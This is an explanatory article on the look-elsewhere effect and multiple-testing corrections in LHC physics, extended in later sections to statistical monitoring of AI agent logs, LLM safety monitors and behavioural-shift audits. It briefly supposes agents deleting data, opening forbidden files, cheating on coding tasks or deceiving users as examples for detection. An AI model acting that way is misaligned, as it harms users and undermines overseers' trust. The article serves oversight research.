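*Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016) reports that ATLAS found an excess near 750 GeV with a local significance of 3.9 sigma, assuming a bump 45 GeV wide. Background alone would produce an excess that significant about once in 21,000 tries. For a narrow bump, the local significance was 2.9 sigma. ATLAS had searched masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and a range of widths. Allowing for all of them, the global significance was 2.1 sigma, or about once in 56 tries, so the trial factor was about 370.

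The CMS excess was smaller. *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015), one of the many theory papers, lists the local and global significances of the CMS excess. The last column of the table comes from the follow-up studies, *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (2016) and *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016).

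| Data | Local | Global | After the 2016 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, 2015 | 3.9 | 2.1 | No significant excess in the new data |
| CMS, 2015 | 2.9 | Below 1 | 0.8 (local) |
| CMS, 2012 and 2015 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 (local) |

If an excess comes from a real particle, its significance should grow roughly with the square root of the amount of data. CMS collected almost four times as much data in 2016 as in 2015, so its 2.9 sigma excess should have risen to about 6 sigma, but it fell to 0.8. The largest excess in the new CMS data was at a different mass, 620 GeV, with a global significance below one sigma.

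The global figures had been a much better guide than the local ones, but they didn't account for two experiments finding an excess at nearly the same mass, which is less likely than either excess alone. On the other hand, each correction covered only a single search for photon pairs. Chekanov and Weik (2026), in *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data*, argue that physicists should also count the mass distributions they have examined, but say this number is hard to establish across all LHC papers.

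### Counting upcrossings

To calculate its global significance, ATLAS simulated many background-only datasets, searched each one over the full range of masses and widths, and recorded its most significant excess. The global p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose recorded excess was at least as significant as the one in the real data. This works well at 2.1 sigma, but five sigma would take about ten million simulations.

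*Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) gives a shortcut based on earlier work by the statistician Davies. At each mass m, physicists calculate a number q(m) that measures how much better the data fit with a signal at that mass than without one. If only the signal's strength is fitted at that mass, the local significance is the square root of q, so q = 16 means four sigma. Plotted against mass, q is a wiggly curve. An upcrossing of a level c is a point where the curve rises through c.

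The curve can exceed c somewhere only if it starts above c at the edge of the range or rises through c at least once. The chance that it starts above c is the local p-value. The chance of at least one upcrossing cannot be greater than the expected number of upcrossings, U(c). Therefore

global p-value ≤ local p-value + U(c).

When c is large, the two sides are almost equal, because a curve that rises through c once very rarely does so again.

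High upcrossings are too rare to count in a small number of simulations. But Davies had shown that U(c) falls in proportion to e^(−c/2), so physicists can count upcrossings at a low level c₀ and extrapolate:

U(c) = U(c₀) × e^(−(c − c₀)/2).

Gross and Vitells tested this on an artificial search for a bump on a smooth background. They ran 100 background-only simulations and counted an average of 4.34 upcrossings at the level 0.5. For a four-sigma excess, c is 16, so U(c) is 4.34 × e^(−7.75), or 0.00187. Adding the local p-value of 0.00006 gives a global p-value of about 0.0019, roughly 30 times the local one. These p-values count deficits as well as excesses. Counting only excesses halves both and leaves the trial factor unchanged. About a million further simulations agreed very well with the formula for large excesses.

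The trial factor also has a simple approximate form. If N stands for U(c₀) × e^(c₀/2), then U(c) = N × e^(−c/2). In the example, N is 5.58. For a large excess, the local p-value is about e^(−c/2) × √(2/(πc)). Dividing U(c) by this gives N√(πc/2). Since the square root of c is the local significance Z,

trial factor ≈ 1 + N√(π/2) × Z.

N is roughly the number of independent regions in the search range, meaning regions far enough apart that their fluctuations are unrelated. Z appears because the search also picks the best mass within each region. With N = 5.58, the formula gives these results:

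| Local significance | Trial factor | Global significance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 22 | 1.9 sigma |
| 4 sigma | 29 | 3.1 sigma |
| 5 sigma | 36 | 4.3 sigma |

The trial factor grows with the local significance, but the loss in sigma gets smaller because p-values fall so steeply.

N depends on what physicists are looking for as well as on the data. A search for narrow bumps has more independent regions than a search for wide ones, so two teams can search the same range of the same data and get different trial factors. A common rule of thumb divides the range by the width of the bump. In an example by Grosso and colleagues, this estimate was about right at three sigma but a third too low at five sigma.

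### The Higgs boson

The evidence for the Higgs boson remained strong after this correction. ATLAS reported a local significance of 5.9 sigma and a global significance of 5.1 sigma over masses from 110 to 600 GeV, which implies a trial factor of about 100. CMS reported a local significance of 5.0 sigma. It used a narrower range of 110 to 145 GeV, so its trial factor was only about 12, but the correction would still reduce its result to about 4.5 sigma.

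Physicists usually apply the five-sigma threshold to the local significance. Grosso and colleagues propose applying it to the global significance instead. Under that rule, CMS would have needed a local significance of about 5.5 sigma. They argue that an analysis can now correct for its own search range, which leaves the five-sigma margin to cover the searches that nobody can count.

*Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Zhang, Ding et al., 2026) gives the ATLAS trial factor as about 26, but defines it at three sigma. If it grew in proportion to the significance, it would be about 50 at 5.9 sigma, still half the other estimate. The disagreement has little practical effect, because doubling the trial factor at this level lowers the global significance by only about 0.1 sigma.

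### Many separate tests

The upcrossing method works for a continuous scan, such as one over mass. When a search consists of separate tests, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. In the CMS search for unusual jets, the largest excess among roughly 250 tests had a local p-value of about 1 in 540, so the corrected global p-value is at most 46 percent.

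This limit holds however the tests are related, but it is too high when they overlap. If all 250 tests had been independent, the exact figure would be 1 − (1 − 1/540)²⁵⁰, or about 37 percent. Many of the CMS tests shared the same events, so the true figure is probably even lower.

Physicists can easily undercount their tests when they combine several channels, meaning different ways a particle could show up. One team combined ATLAS and CMS searches into six channels and reported signs of a new particle at 151 GeV, with a significance of 5.1 sigma locally and 4.8 globally. Fowlie (2021), in *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"*, found that the team had fitted a separate signal strength in each channel but calculated the significance as if it had fitted only one. Six adjustable strengths can match random fluctuations better than one, so the correct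 calculation lowered the significance to 4.1 sigma locally and 3.5 globally.

Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of making even one false claim. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among everything flagged. It has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable false discovery rate, α.
2. Sort the p-values of all n tests from smallest to largest.
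3. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with the limit kα/n.
4. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, then flag that test and every test with a smaller p-value.

Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented set of ten tests, with α set at 0.05. The other five are above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
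| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |

The third test's p-value is above its limit, but the procedure still flags that test because the fourth test's p-value is within its limit. Bonferroni's correction would flag only the first two, since it flags a test only if its p-value is at or below 0.005.

The limits rise with k because a longer list can contain more false alarms without exceeding the same share. If k tests pass a cutoff of kα/n, chance should account for at most about n × kα/n = kα of them, which is a share α of the list.

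Grosso and colleagues compared the corrections on a simulated search with 50 classes of events. Ten classes contained a real signal, with an expected local significance between 2.5 and 4.5 sigma. They corrected each class for its own mass scan, then ran the whole search 3,000 times with a 5 percent error limit.

| Correction across classes | Real signals found, out of 10 | Searches with any false flag | False discovery rate |
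|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 85% | 20% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4.9 | 22% | 4.1% |
| Bonferroni | 3.4 | 4.3% | 1.1% |

Benjamini–Hochberg found about 40 percent more real signals than Bonferroni, but it also raised about one false flag every four searches. It helped most with the weakest signals, finding 15 percent of those at 2.5 sigma, compared with 7 percent for Bonferroni. Both methods missed at least half of the real signals, so an unflagged class may still contain a real signal. The advantage depends on there being several real signals, because with only one, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit is usually the same as Bonferroni's.

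Physicists can also handle separate tests by nesting simulations, as the general searches at CDF and CMS did. In the CMS version, a first set of simulations corrects each distribution's p-value for the scan within it. A second set measures how often background alone produces, in any distribution, a corrected p-value at least as small as the smallest one in the real data. Because the simulated data go through the same search as the real data, this method accounts for overlap between the tests. Zhang and colleagues see the look-elsewhere effect as a mismatch, in which physicists search everywhere but calculate the p-value as if they had looked in one place. If they also search everywhere in the simulations, no further correction is needed.

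### 200,000 comparisons of agents

Suppose a company compares 20 versions of a model on 50 types of task, and sorts their behavior into 200 clusters. For each task type, it tests whether each cluster is more common in each version than in the others. That makes 20 × 50 × 200 = 200,000 tests. If the versions all behave alike, about 200 tests will still have a p-value below 0.001.

Suppose 90 real differences also pass that cutoff. The reviewers then get 290 flags, of which 69 percent are false. Checking them all takes about 48 hours at ten minutes each. With Benjamini–Hochberg and a false discovery rate of 10 percent, they might get 60 flags. The p-value cutoff would then be 60 × 0.1/200,000, or 0.00003, and about six of the flags would be false. Checking them would take ten hours, but the reviewers would miss about 36 of the 90 real differences.

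Bonferroni's correction at 5 percent would require a p-value of 0.05/200,000, or 1 in 4 million. This is almost exactly five sigma, which is not surprising because Rosenfeld was counting a similar number of bumps.

The stricter cutoff makes it less difficult than it might seem to detect a behavior that becomes much more common. Suppose each version completes 1,000 independent runs of each task type, and a behavior normally appears in five of the runs for one type. A version would have to show it in 14 runs to reach a p-value below 0.001, and in 21 to pass Bonferroni's cutoff. If the behavior only doubled, to about ten runs, it would usually fail both tests.

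Shuffling version labels may serve the same purpose for agents as nested simulations do in physics, though the argument here is by analogy. If every version attempted the same tasks, the company could shuffle the labels among the runs of each task, repeat all 200,000 tests, and record the smallest p-value. If 20 of 1,000 such shuffles gave a smallest p-value at or below the real one, the global p-value would be about 2 percent. Shuffling within each task preserves the tendency of runs of the same task to turn out alike. It also accounts for overlap between clusters. This matters because Benjamini–Hochberg guarantees its error rate only if the test results are independent or tend to rise and fall together.

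Comparisons between versions can break that condition. If one version shows an unusually high amount of some behavior, the others seem to show too little. A modified procedure by Benjamini and Yekutieli works for any kind of dependence, but with 200,000 tests it makes every limit about 13 times as strict.

A scan over dates is more like a search over mass. If a team slides a one-week window through a year of logs one day at a time, most neighboring windows contain nearly the same runs, so treating all 359 positions as separate tests would overcorrect. The upcrossing method might help, but only if the significance changes smoothly from day to day, which an abrupt software update could prevent.

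All these corrections deal only with chance, so a harmless difference between versions, such as a new search tool, can still pass them.

### What counts as "elsewhere"

The size of the correction depends on which searches people count. Grosso and colleagues describe how this count can grow. A student may count the mass range in one analysis, the head of a research program may count all the program's analyses, and the director of a laboratory may count every analysis at every experiment, so a three-sigma excess that interests the student may be unremarkable to the director. Physicists usually correct only for the range of their own analysis, but Grosso and colleagues want them to state what they searched and why, so that skeptical readers can make a larger correction.

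A monitoring team also has to choose which comparisons to count. An engineer investigating one complaint about one version may have made a single comparison. The team's weekly report might include 200,000, and the company may have several teams producing such reports. A reasonable rule is to count every comparison that could have led to the same kind of announcement. If the team would have reported a surge in any of 200 clusters, all 200 count, even if the report mentions only one.

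The places searched can include ones that earlier work seemed to rule out. Before the Higgs discovery, experiments at an earlier collider had excluded masses below 114.4 GeV with 95 percent confidence. Grosso and colleagues would still include those masses in the search range, because most physicists would have wanted to claim a strong signal there. Similarly, if a team would still report a surge in a cluster it judged harmless last month, it should count that cluster among the places searched.

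Some of the search may never be written down. Fowlie notes that a full correction would include every test the analysts would have performed if the data had looked different, which nobody can reconstruct afterward. An engineer acting in good faith might also try three ways of clustering the runs, find a striking difference with one, and forget the other two. Keeping a log would at least let later readers count the settings tried.

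### Triage and public claims

The false discovery rate suits triage because it measures how much of the reviewers' time is wasted. The acceptable rate depends on how serious the failure is. A team might accept nine false alarms for each real case of an agent deleting data, but not for each case of an agent writing overly long answers. Grosso and colleagues likewise recommend the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for screening large numbers of event classes, where a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary follow-up study.

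A public claim needs a stricter standard. If a company announces that its new model deceives users more often than the old one, customers and regulators may act on that statement. If it is false, it doesn't help them that 90 percent of the company's other flags were correct. The company should therefore limit the chance of making even one false claim, as Bonferroni's correction does.

For physics, Grosso and colleagues suggest following up anomalies that reach three sigma globally, but claiming a discovery only if new data reach five sigma globally. With 200,000 tests, five sigma globally would require about seven sigma locally. A follow-up that tests only the flagged difference on new runs avoids most of that correction.

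The strict standard applies to claims about how often something happens, not to reports of a single confirmed case.

Claims that a behavior is rare also need care when many behaviors are tested. Physicists routinely exclude particles at 95 percent confidence without correcting for the number of masses tested, because a particle has only one mass and so at most one of those exclusions can be wrong. But an AI agent can misbehave in many ways at once, so several exclusions can be wrong. If 200 kinds of misbehavior each occurred at a rate just above some limit, a team that tested each at 95 percent confidence would wrongly conclude that about ten were below it.

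## What changes when the detector learns from the data or watches without end?

Trial factors work when physicists can count the places they searched or simulate the search. A classifier that trains on the data also searches it, but nobody can list the places searched, because the classifier could learn any pattern its design allows. A monitor that runs for months has a similar problem, since each look at the growing data is another chance of a false alarm.

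### Training as a hidden search

Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025), in *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, started with a simple search of data that contained no signal. They drew 25,000 random points from a two-dimensional bell curve, divided the middle of the plane into 25 squares, and picked the square with the largest excess relative to its expected count. They then calculated the p-value as if they had chosen that square in advance.

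A correct p-value falls below 0.01 one percent of the time. If the squares fluctuated independently, the smallest of 25 p-values would fall below 0.01 about 22 percent of the time (1 − 0.99²⁵). The researchers' p-values were too small, but became correct when the researchers counted the points in the chosen square in a second, independent dataset, where the chance excess did not recur.

A neural network has far more than 25 choices. Each setting of its adjustable numbers, combined with a threshold, selects some region of the data, and training favors settings whose region has a large excess. The result is overfitting, in which the network fits chance fluctuations in its training data as well as any real pattern. Hein and colleagues argue that overfitting and the look-elsewhere effect are the same problem here.

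For a mass scan, physicists can estimate the number of independent regions from the range and the width of the bump. Grosso and colleagues point out that a network has no known width like this. How finely it can divide the data depends on its design and training, so physicists can't calculate its trial factor with the usual formula.

### Three ways to use the same data

Hein and colleagues then moved to the LHC Olympics data, with 120,000 events from the mass window, 120,000 background events for comparison, and four features per event. They trained neural networks and boosted decision trees, which sort events into groups through a series of cuts. They used the window events in three ways:

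- train on all the events, then count the excess in the same events
- train on one half and count in the other
- divide the events into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, repeat until every part has a score, then add up the counts

Physicists call the last method k-folding, and both CMS and ATLAS use it.

| Use of the data | P-values without signal | Classifier's ability to find signal |
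|---|---|---|
| Same events for both | Much too small | Best |
| Two halves | Correct | Worst |
| Five parts | Correct or somewhat too small | In between |

When the researchers used the same events for both steps, some of the calculated p-values were exactly zero even though there was no signal. These zeros occurred with the decision trees and with networks trained for the full 50 passes, and they prevented the researchers from fitting a correction.

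Splitting the data in half avoids the problem but makes the search less sensitive. Half the data contain half the signal, while the typical fluctuation shrinks only by the square root of two, so a five-sigma excess becomes 3.5 sigma. The classifier also has only half as many signal events to learn from, which may be too few if the signal is rare.

K-folding uses every event for the final count and four-fifths of them for each training. Its p-values can still be wrong, even though no classifier scores an event it trained on. Suppose there are two parts, and each determines which region to count in the other. A small chance excess usually appears in just one part, so the two selected regions differ and the bias mostly disappears. But a very large chance excess tends to appear in both, so the same region is selected twice, and the combined count is the same as if the physicists had searched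 all the data at once. The p-values are therefore least reliable when they are very small, which is when physicists are most interested in them. In the bell-curve tests, the error grew as the number of parts increased from two to five and then ten, probably because the training sets overlapped more.

Early stopping can reduce overfitting by ending training when the network no longer improves on a set-aside part of the training data. In the bell-curve tests, early stopping and k-folding together gave correct p-values. But on the LHC Olympics data, networks with early stopping were the worst at finding the signal. A network sometimes began to detect the signal only around the 40th pass through the training data, whereas early stopping usually restored a version from the first ten passes.

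Early stopping barely helped the decision trees. A tree scores each group of events by the fraction of training events in that group that came from the mass window, and chance fluctuations affect that fraction no matter when training stops.

Hein and colleagues conclude that k-folding is a good compromise, because its p-values needed only a small correction and it lost less sensitivity than splitting the data in half. They repeated each test that included a signal just ten times and assumed perfect knowledge of the background, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

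Anyone using k-folding on agent logs should keep all runs of a task in the same part. Otherwise, a detector could learn one task's quirks from four parts and find them again in the fifth, which would look like independent confirmation.

### Rerunning the whole search

Physicists can also use all the data for both steps and measure the bias by repeating the search on background-only simulations, as ATLAS did for its 750 GeV excess. If the detector learns from the data, each repeat must train a new detector and redo every other choice that depended on the data. For example, if a physicist tried three networks and reported the best result, each repeat must try all three and keep the best.

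Grosso and colleagues recommend this method whenever there is enough computing time, because it produces correct p-values without giving up any data. The upcrossing shortcut would reduce the computing time, but it generally fails for trained detectors because their results do not follow the curve it assumes. If training takes ten minutes, one machine can do 1,000 reruns in a week, but it would need 190 years to do the ten million required for five sigma.

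A less flexible detector fits fewer fluctuations, so the correction is smaller and takes less computation to measure. But it may miss a signal confined to a very small region, and nobody can say in advance how much flexibility is enough when searching for something unknown.

### Shuffling the labels

No simulation produces realistic background-only agent runs, but researchers can instead use a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels of real runs, as in the earlier example with 20 model versions. This works because the labels are interchangeable if the two groups behave alike.

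For example, suppose three runs of a new model all open a forbidden file and three runs of the old model do not. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs to label "new", and only one of them picks all three runs that opened the file. The p-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05. The test is exact if the runs are exchangeable, and it works for any measure of difference, including the output of a trained detector.

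Hodoscope has no test of statistical significance, but researchers could add a permutation test in four steps:

1. Summarize and embed every action once, then place all the actions on one map without using the group labels.
2. Find the largest density difference anywhere on the map, for any group.
3. Shuffle the model labels among the runs of each task, keeping each run's actions together, and repeat step 2.
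4. After 999 shuffles, add 1 to the number that gave a difference at least as large as the real one, and divide by 1,000.

This gives a global p-value because step 2 searches the whole map and every group. Step 1 would require a change to Hodoscope, because Zhong and colleagues duplicate actions from smaller groups before drawing the map, so the positions depend partly on the labels. The alternative is to redraw the map after every shuffle. Small groups also have noisier densities, so it would help to divide each difference by its typical size across the shuffles.

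Shuffling single actions instead of whole runs could give a very misleading answer. Suppose two models each attempt 16 tasks once, and one run contains 40 git-history commands while the others contain none. When actions are shuffled, all 40 commands land with the same model less than once in 500 billion shuffles, which looks like overwhelming evidence that the models differ. When whole runs are shuffled, all 40 always stay with one model, so the p-value is 1. That is the right answer, because one run is almost no evidence about which model is more likely to use these commands.

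Suppose that one of 15 models, the number in the Commit0 comparison, uses a trick on three tasks and no other model uses it. Shuffling the labels would assign all three runs to the same model about once in 225 tries, so the p-value could not be much below 0.004, even if those runs contained hundreds of suspicious commands. When the groups attempted different tasks, the labels should be shuffled between whole tasks, with all of a task's runs kept together, and the tasks must be of the same general kind.

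The shuffles would add little to Hodoscope's cost because they don't require repeating the summaries, which account for most of it. With about 11,900 actions, comparing every action with every other takes about 140 million calculations per shuffle, so 1,000 shuffles would probably take less than an hour on an ordinary computer. If the map had to be redrawn for each shuffle and each redrawing took two minutes, 1,000 shuffles would take about 33 hours.

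Like the other corrections for chance, the test cannot distinguish a harmless habit from cheating. It is therefore more useful for comparing the same model in two different weeks, when it is at least plausible to assume that its behavior is identical. The case for using the test with Hodoscope rests on statistical theory rather than a trial with agent logs.

### Looking again and again

Suppose a team tests every day whether the rate of some behavior has changed, using all the data so far, and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.05. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5 percent after one test, about 14 percent after five, 19 percent after ten and 37 percent after 100. These figures are lower than they would be for tests on separate data, because the daily tests share most of their data. But a false alarm is eventually certain if the team never stops testing.

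Repeatedly checking data as they accumulate raises the chance of a false alarm, which particle physicists call the "look-elsewhen" effect or "keep-looking bias". Grosso and colleagues explain that it matters little at five sigma, because the largest significance seen by chance grows extremely slowly as data accumulate. Physicists also tend to analyze a few large datasets instead of checking continuously. Agent monitors often use lower thresholds and check after every run, so they are more exposed to this bias.

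One remedy, alpha-spending, comes from clinical trials, in which researchers want to be able to stop early if a drug clearly works or causes harm. They cap the total probability of a false alarm, for example at 5 percent, and decide in advance how quickly to use up that allowance. A monitor with no end date could use half of what remains at each look, which means 2.5 percent at the first, 1.25 percent at the second, and so on. The total would never exceed 5 percent, but by the 20th look the team would need a p-value below about 1 in 21 million. A slower schedule gives look number k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) of the 5 percent, which allows a p-value of about 1 in 8,400 at the 20th look. Alpha-spending can also account for the data that the looks share, which makes the thresholds less strict.

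### Evidence that multiplies

E-values let a team check the data as often as it likes, without a budget or a schedule. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if nothing unusual is happening. A large value is evidence that something has changed. The simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under a suspected explanation divided by their probability under the ordinary one.

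Suppose a monitor normally flags 0.1 percent of runs, and the team wants to know if the rate rises to 0.3 percent. A flagged run is three times as likely under the higher rate (0.003/0.001), so the team multiplies its evidence by 3. An unflagged run is slightly less likely, so the team multiplies by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998. The evidence starts at 1. At the normal rate, the average multiplier is

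0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × (0.997/0.999) = 1.

The evidence therefore behaves like the money of a gambler playing a fair game. Suppose the gambler starts with $1 and stops on reaching $1,000. The gambler's average money never exceeds $1, so the chance of reaching $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the game lasts. This bound is Ville's inequality. If the team raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1,000, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 0.1 percent, even if it checks after every run forever.

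At a true rate of 0.3 percent, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.003 × ln 3 + 0.997 × ln(0.997/0.999), or about 0.0013 per run. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so an alarm takes roughly 5,300 runs. By then the monitor has flagged about 16 runs, when about five were expected.

Allowing unlimited looks makes the test moderately less efficient. A single test planned for exactly 4,000 runs would need 12 flags to reach a p-value below 0.001, and it would catch the higher rate slightly more than half the time. But the team could not look earlier or extend the test if the result was unclear. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that multiplying likelihood ratios in this way is equivalent to the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test without its lower limit for accepting the ordinary explanation.

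The evidence usually shrinks while nothing is wrong. After 10,000 ordinary runs it is typically around 0.0001, and if the rate then rises, it takes about 12,000 runs to reach 1,000. To avoid this delay, the team can start a new bet of 1 at every run and add all the bets together:

new evidence = (old evidence + 1) × multiplier.

An alarm threshold of 1,000 then guarantees only that false alarms are at least 1,000 runs apart on average, which would be useless for a company with a million runs a day. The company would need a threshold of 365 million to average at least a year between false alarms. The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold, so the monitor would still catch a rise to 0.3 percent within about 15,000 runs, or 22 minutes.

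These calculations assume that runs are independent. If a broken tool causes seven flags in a row on the same task, the evidence rises by a factor of 3⁷, or 2,187, which is enough to trigger an alarm set at 1,000. The team could avoid this by counting each task or user only once.

### When nobody knows what to bet on

In the example, the team had to choose 0.3 percent in advance. The table shows roughly how many runs it takes for the evidence to grow from 1 to 1,000, depending on the actual rate.

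| Actual flag rate | Betting on 0.3% | Betting on the actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | Usually never | 64,000 |
| 0.2% | 35,000 | 18,000 |
| 0.3% | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| 1% | 770 | 490 |

Betting on too small a rise does little harm, but betting on too large a rise can mean missing the change entirely. The table also shows that a wrong baseline can cause false alarms. If the normal rate had been 0.2 percent all along, the team should expect one after about 35,000 runs.

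The team can hedge by splitting its starting dollar among several bets, since the average of several e-values is also an e-value. With equal bets on 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 percent, the total is at least a quarter of what the best bet would be worth with the whole dollar. If the actual rate is 0.3 percent, splitting the dollar adds at most about 1,100 runs.

The same method works for a search over many behaviors. If the team splits its dollar among bets on 200 clusters, each with a normal rate of 0.1 percent, it would catch a rise to 0.3 percent in any one of them after about 9,400 runs, compared with 5,300 when betting on a single cluster. The average of the bets is valid even if the clusters overlap, so the team doesn't need to correct further for the number of clusters or the number of looks.

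But the team still has to list the clusters and choose the rates. A bet spread over every imaginable change would put almost nothing on the one that happens. Grosso and colleagues describe building powerful e-values for a deliberately unspecified alternative as an open problem.

### Tests on language models

Some recent work applies these ideas within a single agent run. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) starts with a verifier, a model that scores after each step how likely the run is to succeed. The method uses a few hundred runs with known outcomes to learn how much more likely a sequence of scores is in failed runs than in successful ones. This ratio measures the evidence that the current run will fail.

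Ville's inequality would give the alarm threshold if the ratios were exact, but they are estimates. The researchers therefore set aside some successful runs, record the highest evidence each one reaches, and choose a threshold that few of them exceed. The table compares methods on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, with a false-alarm limit of 40 percent. That limit is much too loose for most real monitors, but it makes the differences between methods easy to see.

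| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Evidence with a Ville-type threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Evidence with a threshold from held-out runs | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score with a threshold from held-out runs | 12% | 36% |

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found less benefit from the added complexity. Their monitor raises an alarm when the raw score first falls below a fixed threshold, much like the method in the last row. On math problems and harmful conversations, it was competitive with E-valuator and raised alarms earlier. Both studies included the same collection of math problems but monitored different models and used different verifiers, which may explain the disagreement.

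The quality of the score mattered more. With a false-alarm limit of 30 percent on math problems, monitors using a dedicated verifier caught over 90 percent of wrong answers, while monitors using the model's own confidence in its words caught about half. A single run also ends, so developers can set a threshold from complete past runs. E-values have a clearer advantage when the data never stop arriving.

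In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) used betting to compare two versions of a model. They gave both versions the same prompts, scored the answers for toxicity, and trained a small network on earlier answers to tell the versions apart. The network's output on the next pair of answers set the multiplier. An alarm was triggered when the evidence reached 20, which limited the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent.

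The researchers removed the safety training from three models and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time. False alarms stayed below 5 percent for all three models. The network learned what kind of change to test for, but only in the toxicity scores, so the test would miss a change in anything else.

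Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, come closer to a search without a signal model. Before each new text or image arrives, their monitor estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to separate earlier items from later ones. It then multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ × (score of the new item − average score of the calibration items),

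where the calibration items are a sample of ordinary data and λ is a small constant that keeps the evidence above zero.

This also solves most of the overfitting problem. The monitor fixes its classifier before it receives the next item, so each item serves as fresh test data. A classifier that has learned a chance pattern makes a useless bet but does not produce false evidence. The calibration items must stay out of training, for the same reason that physicists separate training and test events.

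In one test, the share of restaurant reviews mentioning ambiance rose from 52 to 88 percent. One version of the monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews. It soon found the right question and was only slightly slower than a detector that used the true difference between the groups. A fixed monitor aimed at a written description of ambiance was surprisingly slow.

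The researchers also tested the monitors on real clinical notes from the University of California, San Francisco, which an AI system had written and doctors had edited. After a known software update, the learning monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones. Monitors using embeddings were the quickest, but the one using questions was easier to act on. Its results showed that doctors were restructuring the notes and removing unnecessary text less often, which matched what the doctors reported.

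All of these changes affected a large share of the data. Zhou and colleagues found that 30 calibration items were enough to control false alarms in their tests, but they proved the guarantee only for very large calibration sets. If a behavior normally occurs in one run in 1,000, there is a 97 percent chance that 30 calibration runs would not contain it. A classifier that detected exactly that behavior would then have an average calibration score of zero, so each ordinary occurrence would raise the evidence and nothing would lower it. Estimating the normal rate to within about ten percent would take roughly 100,000 calibration runs.

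## How does a flag become a finding?

A small global p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for an excess, but the excess could still come from a new particle, a faulty part of the detector or a mistake in the background estimate. Grosso and colleagues therefore treat anomaly detection as a way to choose what to study next, and argue that nobody should claim a discovery from an anomaly search alone.

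### Screening and confirmation

They recommend two steps:

1. In the screening step, physicists search broadly and report a global p-value. Any anomaly above three sigma globally gets a follow-up study, and the team publishes it so that other groups can investigate too.
2. In the confirmation step, physicists state a specific hypothesis based on the anomaly and test it on fresh data. They claim a discovery only if the result reaches five sigma globally.

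The second threshold is easier to reach than it may seem, because a specific hypothesis leaves far fewer places to search and lets physicists tune the analysis to one kind of signal.

The follow-up needs fresh data because nobody would have run it if the first search had found nothing. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* explains that a targeted search of the same data can't give a reliable p-value for this reason. Such a search can still show whether the excess appears in a simpler analysis, but the team should not report a significance from it.

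An experiment that is still running can wait for new data to confirm a flag. For a finished experiment, the paper suggests setting aside 20 to 50 percent of the data before screening begins. Holding out half gives the confirmation as much data as the screening, but reduces a five-sigma screening result to about 3.5 sigma. Holding out 20 percent reduces it only to about 4.5 sigma, but leaves the confirmation with a quarter as much data as the screening. That halves the confirmation's significance, so the targeted search must be twice as sensitive to compensate, which the paper considers a reasonable assumption.

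Developers of AI agents can often produce new runs on demand, so they have less need to hold data back. The exception is when the model or environment no longer exists and only the old logs remain.

### Fixing choices before seeing the result

Fresh data help less if the team adjusts its analysis after seeing the result. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, explains how this can happen without dishonesty. Several values of a selection threshold may work equally well, but each gives a different result by chance. Someone who can see the result may settle on the value that gives the expected answer. Roodman cites a set of measurements comparing the lifetimes of two particles. The measurements agreed so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5 percent of the time.

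Blind analysis hides the result from a team until they have fixed their method, so the result can't influence their choices. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) traces its use in particle physics to Luis Alvarez, who looked at an experiment in which a group claimed to have found free quarks. The group had corrected its raw data in several ways and chosen which runs to accept. Alvarez suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks.

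Physicists searching for a rare decay can hide every event in the region where the signal would appear. For a precise measurement, they can hide the result instead. The KTeV experiment added a secret random number to its result and randomly flipped the sign, so the team could see that a correction had changed the result but not in which direction. The team uncovered the true value one week before announcing it.

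Bump hunts are harder to blind because nobody knows which region to hide. Roodman suggests blinding may still be possible if physicists can estimate the background independently of the region they search, since they can then fix their selection before looking for bumps. For some other hard-to-blind measurements, a team can develop the analysis on part of the data and apply it unchanged to the full set. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) is stricter, requiring a fully blind analysis to leave the early data out of the final result. The team must also agree beforehand to accept whatever result it gets. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* would allow a change only if it would be stupid not to make one, for example if every dark matter candidate had appeared at midnight on the same weekend of each month.

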